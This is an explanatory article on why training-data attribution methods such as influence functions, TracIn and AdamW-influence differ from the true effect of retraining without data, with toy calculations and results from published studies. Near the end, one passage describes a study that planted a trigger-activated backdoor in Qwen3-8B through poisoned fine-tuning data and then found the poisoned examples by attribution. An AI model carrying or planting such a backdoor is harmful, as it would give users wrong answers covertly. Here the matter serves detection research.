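# Why training-data attribution estimates differ from the true effect of removing data

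## What attribution estimates predict and how they are checked

Training-data attribution is the task of estimating how a machine-learning model's behavior would have differed if particular examples had been absent from its training. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that include choosing data for the next model, tracing a generated statement back to its source, and paying the owners of the data. Retraining the model without the examples would measure the difference directly, but each measurement requires a full training run. Attribution methods therefore work from the run that has already taken place, and their estimates often differ from the results of retraining.

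A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. The training data are N examples, such as labeled photographs or passages of text, and the loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. At each of many small training steps, the optimizer computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far they move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does only this, while optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients and rescale each parameter's move. A random seed, the starting value of the computer's random-number generator, determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples.

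An attribution method gives each training example a score for a chosen query, usually the model's loss on one test example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that an example's influence can change considerably with the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed.

### Four versions of the true effect

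The simplest way to check an attribution score is leave-one-out retraining, which means training a new model from scratch on the other N − 1 examples and comparing it with the original on the query. This gives a single answer if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) and training reaches that point, because the initial parameters and the order of the data then don't affect the result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that modern training does not meet these conditions. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and large language models often see each example only once and stop before they converge. A single retrained model therefore differs from the original partly by chance and partly because of the missing example.

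To average out the randomness in training, researchers train many models with the example and many without it, each from its own seed, and compare the mean outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) observe in *MAGIC* that this average describes a training recipe. It does not show how one particular model would have turned out, which is often what people want to know.

Their alternative is to repeat the training run with the same seed and data order, but give the example zero weight wherever it occurs. The output then depends only on the data weights, so a good enough method could in principle predict it perfectly.

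One-update removal is narrower still, deleting the example from a single recorded training step and continuing the run with the same later batches. Wang and colleagues call the resulting change in loss trajectory-specific leave-one-out, or TSLOO. If the run makes several passes over the data, the example still affects training in later passes. In a run that uses every example once, one-update removal is equivalent to the fixed rerun.

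The effect of removing an example can depend on the order of training and on whether training converges. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway toward the next example. If the examples are 10 and then 2, the model moves to 5 and then to 3.5. Without the 10 it ends at 1, so removing the 10 changes the result by −2.5. In the opposite order, the model moves to 1 and then to 5.5, so removing the 10 changes the result by −4.5. The average effect over both orders is −3.5, which matches neither run. If the model were instead trained to convergence on squared error, it would end at the mean of its data, which is 6 with the 10 and 2 without it, so the effect would be −4.

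The sign of an estimate needs checking because conventions differ between papers and sometimes within one. Wang and colleagues define ordinary leave-one-out as the loss with the example minus the loss without it, but reverse the subtraction for one-update removal. Hammoudeh and Lowd call an influence positive when the example improves the prediction.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

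The influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation, which the survey by Deng and colleagues sets out, starts by giving one example z a slightly larger weight in the training loss and asking where the lowest point of the loss moves. Two things decide the answer. The example's gradient measures how hard it pulls on the parameters, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, measures how stiffly the data as a whole resist. Deleting the example means changing its weight by −1/N, so the estimate is

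parameters without z − parameters with z ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian and ∇ℓ(z) is the example's gradient. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the query's output turns it into a predicted change in that output.

The mean of a set of numbers is the value θ that minimizes the average of ½(z − θ)², so the formula can be checked by hand on a small set. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, the second derivative of the loss is 1, and N is 4, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining numbers is 2. The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature from before the removal. Each example contributes ¼ to the curvature, so removing one lowers it from 1 to ¾, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives −2. In this problem, the estimate for a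 single removal is always (N − 1)/N of the true effect, so with a million examples the shortfall would be negligible.

Neural networks raise more serious problems because the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss and a model that has reached the minimum. The Hessian of a large network may also have no usable inverse. Practitioners usually add a small constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal to make the inversion stable.

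Unrolling follows the recorded training run, so it requires neither convexity nor convergence. It first estimates how much leaving out an example would shift the parameters at the step that used it. It then carries that shift through every later step, using each step's learning rate and curvature to calculate how much of it remains. In the toy run that begins with the 10, leaving out the 10 shifts the model by −5 at the first step, and the second step halves the shift to the correct value of −2.5.

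Unrolling and the influence function also treat the timing of training examples differently. Wang and colleagues note that an influence function uses only the final model, so it gives two copies of the same example the same score wherever they occur in training. Under one-update removal, an early copy and a late copy can have quite different effects. In their illustration, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it.

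### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one example from a large dataset usually has an effect too small to observe easily, and testing every example would require a separate retraining for each one. Most evaluations therefore remove many examples at once. The usual metric is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. *Daunce* (2025), which presents an attribution method based on uncertainty estimates, uses 2,000 subsets that each contain half the data; Ilyas and Engstrom drop between 1% and 20%.
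2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query. If the target is the average over seeds, train several models per subset and average them.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by observed output, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's rank correlation). Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1.
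5. Average the result over many queries.

The four numbers from before can serve as a dataset, with their mean as the model's output. Removing the 10 has an estimated effect of −1.5 on the mean, so its score, or estimated contribution to the mean, is +1.5. The same formula gives scores of −0.75 for the 1, −0.5 for the 2 and −0.25 for the 3. There are six ways to keep half the data. The last column shows a deliberately faulty method that swaps the scores of the 1 and the 2.

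| Numbers kept | Mean after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 1, 3 | 2.0 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2, 3 | 2.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| 1, 10 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2, 10 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3, 10 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The influence scores rank all six subsets correctly, so their LDS is 1. The faulty scores reverse two pairs of adjacent subsets, but their LDS is still 0.89.

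The LDS is perfect here even though every prediction in that column is half the true size. For example, keeping only 1 and 2 lowers the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5, but the predicted change is −1.25. The LDS also does not check the sign of individual scores. Adding 1 to each of the four scores makes them all positive, as if even the value 1 pulled the mean upward. Since every subset has two members, each sum rises by 2, so the order and the LDS stay the same. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) states the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged, so the measure cannot show whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude.

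When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against true losses, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC, two widely used approximate methods, had the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled for the plots. A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) is therefore good evidence that a method can rank subsets of data by the loss they will produce, but weak evidence that it can predict how much the loss will change.

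The LDS is itself an estimate, and it is inaccurate when computed from too few subsets or seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the usual calculation is biased when there are few subsets, and that seed noise, the variation between runs with different seeds, pulls the score toward zero even for a perfect attribution method. On a small image classifier, correcting the bias made the LDS from 32 subsets as accurate as the uncorrected LDS from 96, measured against a reference computed from 300.

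### Where the disagreements come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of unrolling methods into three groups. One of these, config-level error, occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The two procedures can differ in the optimizer, the make-up of the batches, the order of the data or the learning-rate schedule. If the last three were logged during training, the method can replay them, but a formula derived for SGD remains wrong for a model trained with AdamW.

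Algorithm-level error is the approximation error that remains even when the formula matches the procedure. It comes mainly from treating a curved response as a straight line, as the influence function did when it predicted −1.5 for the mean. Simplifying the Hessian adds to it.

System-level error is hardware noise. Floating-point rounding and the varying order of operations on a graphics processor can make two runs differ even when their code, seed and data are identical. This noise affects the retrained model used as the standard as much as it affects the estimate, so a better attribution formula cannot remove it. Deng and colleagues found that it was small compared with the other two kinds of error in their experiments.

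Their scheme measures everything against one target, one-update removal in a recorded run, so it leaves out two other sources of disagreement. One is seed noise, because the recorded run fixes the seed. The other is a mismatch between the quantity being estimated and the quantity used to check it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes the need to separate the target from its approximation as a main lesson of recent work. It cites Bae and colleagues' finding that practical influence functions can track a quantity other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Their 2022 analysis splits the gap between influence functions and retraining into five parts.

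In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ranking of training examples depends on the question asked, apart from approximation error. They used a regularized logistic regression on small images of clothing, which allows near-exact calculation, and changed one element of the question at a time. The ranking changed substantially when they measured the query's logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability) instead of its loss, and when they reweighted an example instead of removing it. Changing the training process had the largest effect. The ranking for a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse-Hessian response, which describes a model that settles at a new minimum.

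The choice between measuring effects on the loss and on the logit also matters in practice. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, then used TracIn, a method that adds up gradient similarities over the course of training, to find the bad labels. Scoring examples by their effect on the correct class's logit instead of the loss raised the average precision from 0.35 to 0.60. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the examples and retraining improved test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points with the logit and by 1.06 with the loss. But the logit is not always the better measure, since the same switch lowered the average precision from 0.54 to 0.42 for LiSSA, an influence-function method. Two methods that rank the examples differently may both be correct if they estimate different quantities, but if they estimate the same quantity, at least one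 of them contains approximation error.

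## Influence functions compared with retraining: five separate gaps

Koh and Liang reported good agreement between influence functions and retraining in 2017, but the deep network in their comparison had only 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the comparison on larger networks. For one test image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and retrained the network without each one in turn. The rank correlation between the estimated and observed changes in loss was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one.

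Weight decay, network width and the choice of test image also affected how well influence estimates correlated with retraining results. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation there was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For the 2,600-parameter network on MNIST, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

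On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations fell below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes over the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations don't show whether the estimates or the retraining runs were at fault. Three years later, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) revisited these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and still described the reason for the fragility as unclear.

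### From retraining to the influence function in five steps

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the possible causes of the gap between influence estimates and retraining. They started with leave-one-out retraining and changed one element at a time until the procedure matched what an influence function computes. After each change, they measured how much the resulting model differed from the previous one.

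In the table below, θ₀ is the initial parameters and θₛ is those at the end of ordinary training. J(θ) is the average loss over all N training examples, and ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on the deleted example z. Subtracting ℓ(z, θ)/N removes z's term from the average. λ is the damping, and D(θ, θₛ) measures how far the model's predictions have moved.

| Step | What training minimizes | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
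| Retraining from scratch (cold start) | J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/N | θ₀ |
| 1. Warm start | J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/N | θₛ |
| 2. Proximity | J(θ) − ℓ(z, θ)/N + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ |
| 3. Non-convergence | D(θ, θₛ) − ℓ(z, θ)/N + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | θₛ |
| 4. Linearization | As in step 3, with straight-line outputs and a quadratic loss | θₛ |
| 5. Solver | No training: an algorithm approximates the solution of step 4 | θₛ |

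A warm start continues training from the finished model instead of from random parameters. The two give the same result if the loss has a single lowest point, but a network with more parameters than training examples usually has many equally good solutions, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The model fits one training example exactly when a + b = 4 and another when a = 3, so training on squared error ends at a = 3 and b = 1. Without the second example, any pair that adds up to 4 is a perfect fit. Training from scratch raises a and b equally and stops at 2 and 2. A warm start begins at 3 and 1, where the loss is already zero, so nothing changes. Removing the second example therefore lowers a by 1 when the model is retrained from scratch and by 0 with a warm start. The influence function also gives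 0, because the model fits the removed example exactly, so that example's gradient is zero.

The proximity step accounts for damping. Adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal is equivalent to penalizing movement away from θₛ, so a damped influence function describes a model kept near its current parameters. In the dataset of 1, 2, 3 and 10, damping of 1 doubles the curvature and halves the estimate for removing the 10, from −1.5 to −0.75. Bae and colleagues used much weaker damping, 0.001 for most models, but even that strongly restrains movement in directions where the loss is almost flat.

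The non-convergence step deals with models that stopped training early. Suppose training on the same four numbers stops when the model is at 3, short of the mean of 4. If training continues without the 10, the model moves to 2, a change of −1. If it continues on all four numbers, the model moves to 4, a change of +1. Removing the 10 therefore accounts for a change of −2, and the extra training for +1. To exclude the effect of extra training, Bae and colleagues replaced J(θ) with a term that has its minimum at θₛ.

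The linearization step treats the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters and the loss as a quadratic function of the outputs. The solution is then the damped influence function, computed with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that leaves out the network's own curvature and has no negative eigenvalues. Solver error arises because nobody can invert this matrix exactly for a large network. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, which approximates the inverse iteratively and stops after a fixed number of steps. Later solvers can reduce this error, but not the first three gaps.

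### The proximal Bregman response function

The objective in step 3 defines what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It has three terms.

The first term, D(θ, θₛ), is an average over the training examples. For an example with label t, let y be the new model's output and yₛ the output of the finished model. The example contributes the Bregman divergence

L(y, t) − L(yₛ, t) − ∇L(yₛ, t) · (y − yₛ),

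where L is the loss. This is the gap between the loss at the new output and the value that a straight line drawn at the old output would predict. It is zero if the output stays the same, and it cannot be negative if the loss is a convex function of the output. For the squared error ½(y − t)², it simplifies to ½(y − yₛ)², so the label drops out. With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), minimizing this term amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions in place of the true labels.

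The second term, −ℓ(z, θ)/N, rewards a higher loss on the deleted example. The third, (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖², is the damping penalty. Together, the three terms describe a model that gets worse on z while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

For the model that stopped at 3, the PBRF without damping is the value of θ that minimizes ½(θ − 3)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 10)², which is about 0.67, a change of −2.33. The influence function predicts a change of (3 − 10)/4 = −1.75, again three quarters of the PBRF change. With fully converged training, removing the 10 changes θ by −2. These three changes are close in this simple problem, but they can be very far apart in a neural network.

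### How large each gap was

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained on the full dataset for K epochs and then deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The runs from scratch lasted 1.5K epochs and used the original batch order for the first K. The runs from θₛ lasted 0.5K epochs, so both kinds of model had the same total training. They measured each gap as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data. The models included multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers), convolutional image classifiers and a small transformer language model.

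| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
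| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales. They are distances, so their sum is an upper limit on the total discrepancy. The first three gaps made up most of that sum in every neural network, but the proximity gap was not always large. For AlexNet, it was smaller than the solver error. In the transformer, the linearization and solver errors were not negligible, but each was less than a tenth of the non-convergence gap.

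The regularized logistic regression met the influence function's assumptions of convexity and convergence, and all five gaps were zero to three decimal places.

Bae and colleagues also correlated the influence estimates with the observed changes in loss on test examples. For two of the networks on MNIST, the results were:

| Reference | Perceptron, linear (Pearson) | Perceptron, rank (Spearman) | ResNet-20, linear (Pearson) | ResNet-20, rank (Spearman) |
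|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Warm-start retraining | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The figures in the first two rows are imprecise. With 20 deletions, unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5% of the time. The paper's appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison as the −0.55. But the contrast with the PBRF is far too large to be due to chance, and it also appeared in the other networks. The weakest match was a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet, a small convolutional network.

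A further experiment shows how much of the failure came from the extra training. Bae and colleagues continued training from θₛ twice, once on all the data and once without the deleted example, and used the difference between the results as the effect of the removal. This raised the linear correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. An ordinary warm start has no such control run, so its measured effect of removing the example includes the effect of longer training.

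Basu and colleagues also retrained from the finished model, for about 6% of the original number of steps in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, so the warm-start gap cannot explain their low correlations. Extra training and damping can explain at least part of them. Basu and colleagues had checked that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, whereas Bae and colleagues found large differences between cold and warm starts. This may be because earlier studies, according to Bae and colleagues, used strong weight decay or trained to convergence, both of which shrink the gap.

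Bae and colleagues then varied the training conditions for a multilayer perceptron on a tenth of MNIST:

- Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, in line with earlier findings that wide networks behave more linearly. Depth had no strong effect, which contradicts what Basu and colleagues had reported.
- Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.
- Stronger weight decay reduced all five gaps, because it brings the loss closer to being convex.
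- Stronger damping reduced the solver and linearization errors but increased the proximity gap.
- Removing more examples at once increased the warm-start gap and sharply increased the linearization error.

Tuning an influence function can be misleading. For example, more damping makes the computation more stable and accurate, but it also moves the computed quantity further from the effect of retraining.

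### Why the estimates fade as training continues

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined many of the same assumptions mathematically and found that convexity matters less than most researchers had believed. If the Hessian is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point close to the original one, and the influence function correctly estimates where it is. But a new training run isn't guaranteed to end there, which is the same problem as the warm-start gap.

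They also found that the most negative eigenvalue of their ResNet's Hessian was about −5, while the regularization was only about 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to make the curvature positive in every direction, and damping that strong would create a large proximity gap. They instead compute the influence function only in the directions with the strongest curvature and hold the other directions fixed.

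The assumption that they could not repair is that a small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the final parameters. For training with SGD, they proved that if the weight changes by ε, the distance between the two models is at most

C × ε × S × (1 + exp(2 × A × S)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move, and C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient. An exponential bound may be far too pessimistic in practice, so they also measured the distance. They gave 16 examples extra weight and continued training BERT, a language model, and a ResNet image classifier. In both models the distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

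They then tested how long influence scores stay accurate. Starting from a saved model, they slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and continued training with the same batches in the same order. After every step, they compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores from the saved model. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly dropped and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. Seed noise cannot explain the decline because all random choices were fixed.

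This result is compatible with the tiny linearization errors in Bae and colleagues' experiments because the two groups tested straight-line estimates under different conditions. The PBRF penalizes changes in the parameters and predictions, which keeps the model in a region where a straight line is accurate. Schioppa and colleagues let training continue without that penalty, and the model soon left the region.

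Someone who has only a finished model, and no record of how it was trained, cannot repeat the original training. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training as the reference, with adjustments and averaging. The scores then measure how sensitive the finished model is to each example. In tests on tabular, image and text data, simple gradient methods sometimes matched this reference closely but became less accurate as the further training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but their accuracy was surprisingly low. Their close match with the PBRF therefore does not extend to every local reference.

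### When the local effect is the one a user needs

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, and that they seemed fragile because researchers compared them with the wrong reference. Their experiments support this for single deletions in fairly small networks. Accurate PBRF estimates may not help a user who wants to know the effect of retraining without the data.

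The PBRF works well for finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST and ranked every image by its estimated influence on its own loss. Checking the top fifth of the PBRF ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence-function ranking worked similarly well. A random check of the same size would find about 20%. The ranking only has to put suspicious images near the top for a person to check, so it doesn't need to predict how the model would have turned out without each one.

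Influence functions are also suitable for correcting a single wrong prediction. Schioppa and colleagues retrieved the 50 training examples that most supported a wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this worked much better than relabeling random examples of the same class. With the ResNet, where the influence scores had been less accurate, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

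Unlearning, by contrast, aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, for example after a person has asked a company to delete their records. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from those records, and its first term preserves that model's predictions, including the one on the deleted example. In the model with parameters a and b, the influence function predicts no change, so an unlearning method based on it would leave a at 3, whereas a model that had never seen the example would have a at 2. A commenter on the LessWrong post *if influence functions are not approximating leave one out* pointed out more generally that learning an example and later unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it. The post recommends treating influence scores as a source of hypotheses about how a change in the data would affect a model, since there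 was little evidence that they could predict such effects reliably.

A developer who has found a harmful behavior may ask whether the model would still show it if certain data had been left out. Li and colleagues define an influence question by three choices: the behavior to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that follows. The developer wants to know how the model would behave if the data were removed completely and the model were trained again, whereas an influence function usually estimates how slightly reweighting the data would change the loss at a nearby minimum. Because all three choices differ, a more accurate influence function would not necessarily answer the developer's question better.

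The scores can still identify the training examples that cause a behavior. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on science questions that included poisoned examples. These taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts, and the attack worked 80.9% of the time. The researchers then ranked the training examples with TracIn, the gradient-similarity method. Ranking by influence on the logit of the wrong answer identified the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.87, compared with 0.48 when ranking by influence on the loss for the whole response. Removing the top-ranked tenth of the data cut the attack's success rate to about 5% and barely changed accuracy on clean questions. But this was a favorable case, because the poisoned examples were the only source of the behavior.

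Most knowledge in a language model has many sources. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For facts from Wikipedia, they removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one half. The full model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the data, and only 261 of these disappeared after the removal. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and some of the changes may be due to chance because the study used a single seed.

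Sindlinger and colleagues then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences, using only cases in which the removal had made a difference. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the relevant pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did, while a standard keyword search reached 100%. For Wikipedia facts, only 19% of the top ten examples from the most consistent of the three methods mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one half, such as Paris without France.

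Some of those sentences may have had a real effect, since frequent mentions of Paris can make it a more likely answer to any question about a capital. Part of the result also comes from the scoring, because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gave extra weight to very short sentences. The test also does not show the effect of removing only the ten highest-ranked sentences. About 400 of the known facts survived the removal of far more text than that, and a ranking of individual sentences cannot show whether the remaining data would be enough for a model to learn the same fact.

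## Models trained with AdamW but scored with a formula for plain gradient descent

Unrolling estimates the effect of removing an example by tracing its influence through the recorded training steps, so the formula has to match the optimizer used in training. Most unrolling formulas assume plain SGD, but developers train nearly all large language models with AdamW or a similar optimizer. Deng and colleagues call this problem "optimizer mismatch" and identify it as the main configuration-level error in the methods they studied.

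### The formula for plain gradient descent

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compared the recorded run with an imagined one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but leaves out one example z. Suppose the run has n steps and uses z once, at step k. Their estimate is

parameters without z − parameters with z ≈ (I − ηₙHₙ) × … × (I − ηₖ₊₁Hₖ₊₁) × (ηₖ/B) × ∇ℓ(z, θₖ),

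where η is the learning rate at each step, H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, B is the batch size, θₖ is the model just before step k, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At step k, z contributes (ηₖ/B) × ∇ℓ(z, θₖ) to the optimizer's update. Removing z removes that term, so this first shift is exact.

Each factor in brackets then gives the effect of one later step on the shift. If the model's parameters have moved by a small amount d, the gradient on the next batch changes by about H × d. The next step therefore changes by −η × H × d, which leaves a shift of (I − ηH) × d. The shift stays the same in directions where the curvature is zero and grows where it is negative. Where the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step keeps 90% of the shift, so about 12% remains after 20 steps.

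Hara and colleagues compute the scores backward. They start with the gradient of the query's output at the end of training and multiply it by the bracketed factors from the last step to the first. At each step, they take the dot product of the current vector with the gradient of every example in the batch. One pass backward through the training steps scores all the training examples for one query. Each step uses the product of the Hessian and a vector, which takes little more computation than a gradient, so they never have to compute the full Hessian. The method does require saving the parameters, batch and learning rate of every step during training.

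Wang and colleagues later rearranged the calculation so that a single backward pass serves all queries, and replaced each Hessian with an average of products of the examples' gradients. Deng and colleagues used this version as the SGD formula in their comparisons.

### What AdamW does with a changed gradient

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares. With g as the batch gradient, each step performs three updates:

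m ← β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v ← β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

θ ← (1 − ηw) × θ − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here w is the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After t steps, m̂ is m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ is v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v mostly reflects the last thousand or so.

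Under SGD, deleting an example from a batch has exactly the same effect as shifting the parameters after that step, because the step is proportional to the gradient and the optimizer stores no gradient history. This equivalence fails under AdamW because the step is not proportional to the gradient, and the deletion also changes the running averages m and v, which influence later steps.

Deleting a training example can change the first SGD step without changing the first Adam step. Suppose a model has one parameter, and deleting an example lowers the batch gradient from 1.0 to 0.5. Under SGD, the step shrinks from η to 0.5η. Adam (AdamW without weight decay) divides the first gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. In the original run, m̂ = 1.0 and v̂ = 1.0, so the parameter moves by η × 1.0/√1.0 = η. After the deletion, m̂ = 0.5 and v̂ = 0.25, so it moves by η × 0.5/√0.25 =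 η. If the deletion had changed the gradient to −0.5 instead, Adam would have taken a full step in the opposite direction.

The deletion still affects both averages. Suppose the gradient is 1.0 at every later step in both runs, so that curvature has no effect. The second step is then 3.5% shorter in the run without the example than in the original run. The table gives the total shift in units of the learning rate. A positive number means the run without the example has moved less far.

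| Steps taken | Shift under SGD | Shift under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

At first the smaller gradient slows the model through m. That effect fades within a few dozen steps, but v stays too small for much longer. Since Adam divides by the square root of v, every later step is slightly too long, and the run without the example eventually moves ahead. After 100 steps, the SGD formula predicts a shift of about the right size but with the wrong sign. The first gradient has an unusually large effect on v, so deleting an example used later in training would normally have a smaller effect of this kind.

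Delayed effects also appear in real networks. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, changed the gradient of one step, then trained the changed and unchanged models on identical batches. They wanted to predict which changes would have the largest effect on the loss over the next 12 steps. For a small convolutional network, the size of the effect after one step had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the largest later effect. A calculation that also tracked AdamW's two moment estimates reached 0.89. For a multilayer perceptron, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.76. The changes replaced the gradient of an entire batch, which is a much larger disturbance than deleting one example.

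### AdamW-influence

Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolling for AdamW, which they call AdamW-influence. It removes a fraction α of z's contribution from the batch gradient at step k, rather than shifting the parameters. The original run is α = 0, and complete removal is α = 1. The method calculates how quickly the parameters, m, and v begin to change as α rises from 0, and tracks those changes through the rest of training.

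Let g_z be z's share of the batch gradient, and let dθ, dm and dv be the three rates of change. At step k, they begin with

dm = −(1 − β₁) × g_z and dv = −2 × (1 − β₂) × g × g_z.

The change in the parameters at any step combines the changes in both averages:

dθ ← (1 − ηw) × dθ − η × [dm̂/(√v̂ + ε) − m̂ × dv̂/(2√v̂ × (√v̂ + ε)²)].

The first term in the square brackets is the effect of a smaller average gradient, and the second is the effect of dividing by a smaller number. In the first-step example, g is 1.0 and g_z is 0.5, so both terms are −0.5 and their difference is zero. The method therefore correctly predicts that the first step does not change.

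At each later step, the shifted parameters alter the batch gradient by H × dθ, and this alters the averages in turn:

dm ← β₁ × dm + (1 − β₁) × H × dθ

dv ← β₂ × dv + 2 × (1 − β₂) × g × (H × dθ)

These updates are linear in the three rates of change, dθ, dm and dv, so one matrix per training step can update a vector that combines them, just as I − ηH updates the shift under SGD. Removing the moments and the rescaling gives the formula of Hara and colleagues.

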